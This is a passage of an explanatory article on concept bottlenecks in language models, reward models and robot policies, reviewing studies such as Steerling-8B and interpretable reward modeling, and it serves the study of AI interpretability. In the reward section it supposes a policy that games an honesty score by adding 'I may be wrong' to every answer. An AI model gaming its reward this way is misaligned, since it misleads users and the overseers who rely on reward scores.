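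The driver would have learned nothing from an unnamed concept such as *Prism*'s C16, but would not have formed a false expectation about cyclists either. The false name also makes corrections risky. If the car slows in an empty narrow lane and the driver sets "close to cyclist" to 0, the new value is correct according to the name, but it also removes the policy's caution about the narrow lane.

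## Can concept bottlenecks explain language models and general-purpose robots?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. The basic training is behaviour cloning on human-written text. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards for answers that people prefer.

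A concept list that suits a driving planner is far too short for a language model. CW-Net used 8 or 10 concepts to choose among 146 paths. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a language model with no other input would have only 1,024 ways to continue any text. If a recipe and a rental contract matched on all ten concepts, the model would have to continue them in the same way. Researchers have avoided this problem by classifying text instead of generating it, by adding unnamed units, or by using an enormous list of concepts.

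### Sorting texts

Text classifiers came first, and their results don't concern a policy, because the model gives each text one label and stops. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes restaurant reviews in which the concept "food" can be positive, negative or unknown. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, extended the idea to datasets of up to 560,000 texts, in five steps:

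1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A small embedding model scores how similar each text is to each concept. This took 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, whereas having a language model label just 1,000 texts took 8.8 hours.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's correct label.
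4. The language model and a new concept layer train to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A weighted sum learns to turn the concept values into a class, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero.

| Task | Concepts | Accuracy without the correction | Accuracy with it | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews (SST2) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
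| News topics | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The corrected models match ordinary ones, but the correction edits the concept labels using each example's correct class. If a negative review praises the lobster, the correction sets its "amazing flavors" label to zero, because that concept belongs to the positive class. The concept then partly means "this is a positive review", which is a form of leakage introduced through the labels.

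Sun and colleagues also asked crowdworkers how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. The workers preferred the new model's explanations about half the time and the earlier approach's 29% of the time. Sun and colleagues call both results "faithfulness", but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms the second measures plausibility, since the workers could not see how either model reached its answer.

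An intervention gives better evidence. Deleting the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as containing complaints about prices. The concept therefore mostly did what its name suggests.

### Writing text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues put the concept layer between the body of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and the final layer, which scores every possible next token. The concepts were the datasets' own class labels, so the news model had four (world, sport, business and technology). Four numbers don't hold enough information to generate an article, so the model also has a side channel of unnamed units alongside the concepts.

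Adversarial training is meant to stop the side channel of unnamed units from duplicating the concepts. A small classifier learns to predict the concept from these units, while the units learn to make it assign equal probability to each possible answer. If this works, information about the topic can reach the output only through the named concepts.

The researchers then set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

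| Dataset | Classes | Steering success, with contest | Steering success, without | Perplexity, concept model | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews (SST2) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Sun and colleagues call the two models' perplexities similar because garbled text can reach about 500, but perplexity for Yelp reviews doubled. The contest clearly made steering more reliable.

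These results concern actions if tokens count as a language model's actions, but they show control over the topic rather than explaining each choice of token. Suppose the news model writes "goalkeeper" where it could have written "referee". The value for "sport" favours both words, so the choice between them probably depended on the unnamed units. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), the goal is likewise to control a whole sequence, in this case a protein.

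### A list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs has gone furthest in lengthening the list of concepts. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company announced a language model with eight billion weights, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling fills in gaps within a block of text instead of writing strictly from left to right, so its state is a partly completed text and its action is to fill a gap.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report that followed in June, describes the concept layer. It sits just before the final layer and splits the network's embedding h into three parts:

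h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' contributions, u is the sum of the unnamed concepts' contributions, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the final layer's weights for token y.

The split is exact only because the remainder, ε, is defined as h − k − u, so even random concept vectors would give an exact split. The three parts always add up to h, which means everything in the embedding still reaches the output and the layer is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense. Training discourages the model from relying on ε by randomly dropping parts of it, and Guide Labs accepts that a large remainder would make the split "practically vacuous".

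By its measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to token scores. If the named concepts added 2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for 89% of the score but named concepts for only 22%. *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's review from Classmethod, counts 101,196 unnamed concepts, three for every named one. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

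A language model named most of the 33,732 concepts. It tagged 44 million short passages, a program grouped the tags into clusters, and the language model named the clusters, producing about 33,606 concepts. The other 126 or so, which cover tone, references to demographic groups and alignment, came from lists that Guide Labs drew up. A smaller trained model then labelled the whole training corpus.

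Guide Labs checked some of the names with people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. In a second test, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The machine's names are evidently good when the words form a recognisable idea. The tests don't show that Steerling's internal value for a concept responds only to that idea.

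In one of the report's examples, Steerling is asked "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" Its answer recommends spreading the risk, and the largest named contribution comes from "Risk and Danger", followed by "Investing and Capital Markets". These concepts show the answer's topic, but a reply that recommended the gamble could involve the same two. The concept labels in training also cover the passage being filled in, so a high value may partly be a prediction of the text Steerling is about to generate. A similar doubt applies to CW-Net, whose "approaching stopped vehicle" concept may have partly measured the decision to brake.

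A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept values to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where changing a named concept changes the token scores by an amount anyone can calculate. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which may already have determined the output. The same limit applies to most concept models for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that these models rely on a ready-made list of concepts or a single concept layer near the output.

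### What the concept layer cost

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Steerling scores 46.4% and Llama 3 8B scores 65.4%. Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10% of its peers on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The result is respectable for the computing power used, but the peers are small models from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from differences in data and training.

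Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer, and found that the layer added a small penalty that did not grow with size. The company describes these experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the small models with the layer differ in the computing power they used by a factor of only about 30. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them.

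The company introduced a platform called Clarity on its home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, in June 2026. It advertises Clarity as a way to show which part of a prompt was responsible for an output, which is closer to a heat map over words than to a concept explanation. The technical report discusses agents, which use tools as well as write text, only as a future prospect.

### Putting concepts in the reward

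Concepts can also go into the training signal. To train a language model on people's preferences, engineers usually build a reward model, which scores answers and learns from pairs in which one answer was preferred. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, split that score into ten concepts, including correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity:

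r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) cₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, cₖ is the answer's score on concept k, and wₖ is that concept's weight for this prompt. Suppose that for a question about medicine, correctness has a weight of 3 and verbosity has a weight of −1. An answer that scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.8 on verbosity gets a total of 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9. A shorter, less accurate answer that scores 0.4 and 0.2 gets 1.0. The model converts the difference of 0.9 into a 71% probability that people prefer the longer answer. A person can read the concept scores and the weights, but a neural network computes the weights from the prompt, and that computation remains unexplained.

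Each pair of answers could need ten extra labels, one for each concept, so Laguna and colleagues choose which to request. They estimate how much each label would teach the model:

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions

(The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which could never give a positive gain.) Suppose the model's average prediction gives each answer a 50% chance of being the more honest one. If every plausible version of the model predicts 50%, the pair is probably a close call, and the gain is zero. If half the versions give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, a label would resolve their disagreement, and the gain is about 0.53 bits. LICORICE uses much the same idea to choose which states to label.

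On a public set of answers from 17 language models, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. Requesting labels where the concept scores were most uncertain brought no clear benefit. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment shows agreement with how GPT-4o labels honesty rather than with how people would.

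Laguna and colleagues did not train a language model with the reward, and doing so would have produced an ordinary black-box policy. A readable reward shows what training favoured, but not how the policy arrives at an answer. If the reward model's honesty score rises whenever an answer contains "I may be wrong", the policy can learn to add that phrase everywhere. An engineer could find the fault in the reward model, but nothing inside the policy would be labelled "honesty".

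The car was different because its scoring network chose the path during every drive, so explaining the score explained the choice. A reward model could likewise choose a language model's answer if the system generated several and returned the one with the highest score. The concepts would then explain why that answer was chosen over the others, but not why the language model generated any of them.

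### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Named concepts are hard to make precise enough for these models, even though most start from a network trained on pictures and text and so might seem well suited to them. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026), one action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the robot's hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The model plans 50 actions at a time, or 350 numbers. A concept such as "cup is left of plate" isn't enough to work out how many millimetres to move. Exact positions could serve as concepts, as they did in Grupen's kitchens, but a general-purpose robot would need them for any object a person might mention.

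The recent tests on these models involve physical actions, but they look for concepts inside ordinary trained models instead of making the models act through a bottleneck. The most encouraging, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), found that training for robot control had repurposed less than a quarter of the neurons in one type of layer, and that many of the rest still represented recognisable concepts. Activating "slow" made the robot's hand move more slowly, which is causal evidence that a concept can influence movement. It doesn't show that "slow" explains any particular slow movement, since the model has many other routes from image to action.

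These models may use the instruction less than people assume. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images without the instruction and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instruction. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the task could usually be inferred from the image. This shows that a model can succeed at these tasks without the instruction, but it doesn't prove that the model that received the instruction ignored it.

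*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) runs a more direct test. It records the states from one successful run and gives the model different instructions at the same moments in that run, so any change in the planned movement must come from the words. It also uses the model's own output layer to translate the model's intermediate activity into movements, which shows how the plan develops inside the network. A concept display on such a robot could have the problem in the paper's title. "Asked for the red cup" could be easy to read from the model's activity, and correct every time, while the arm reaches for whatever usually stands in that spot.
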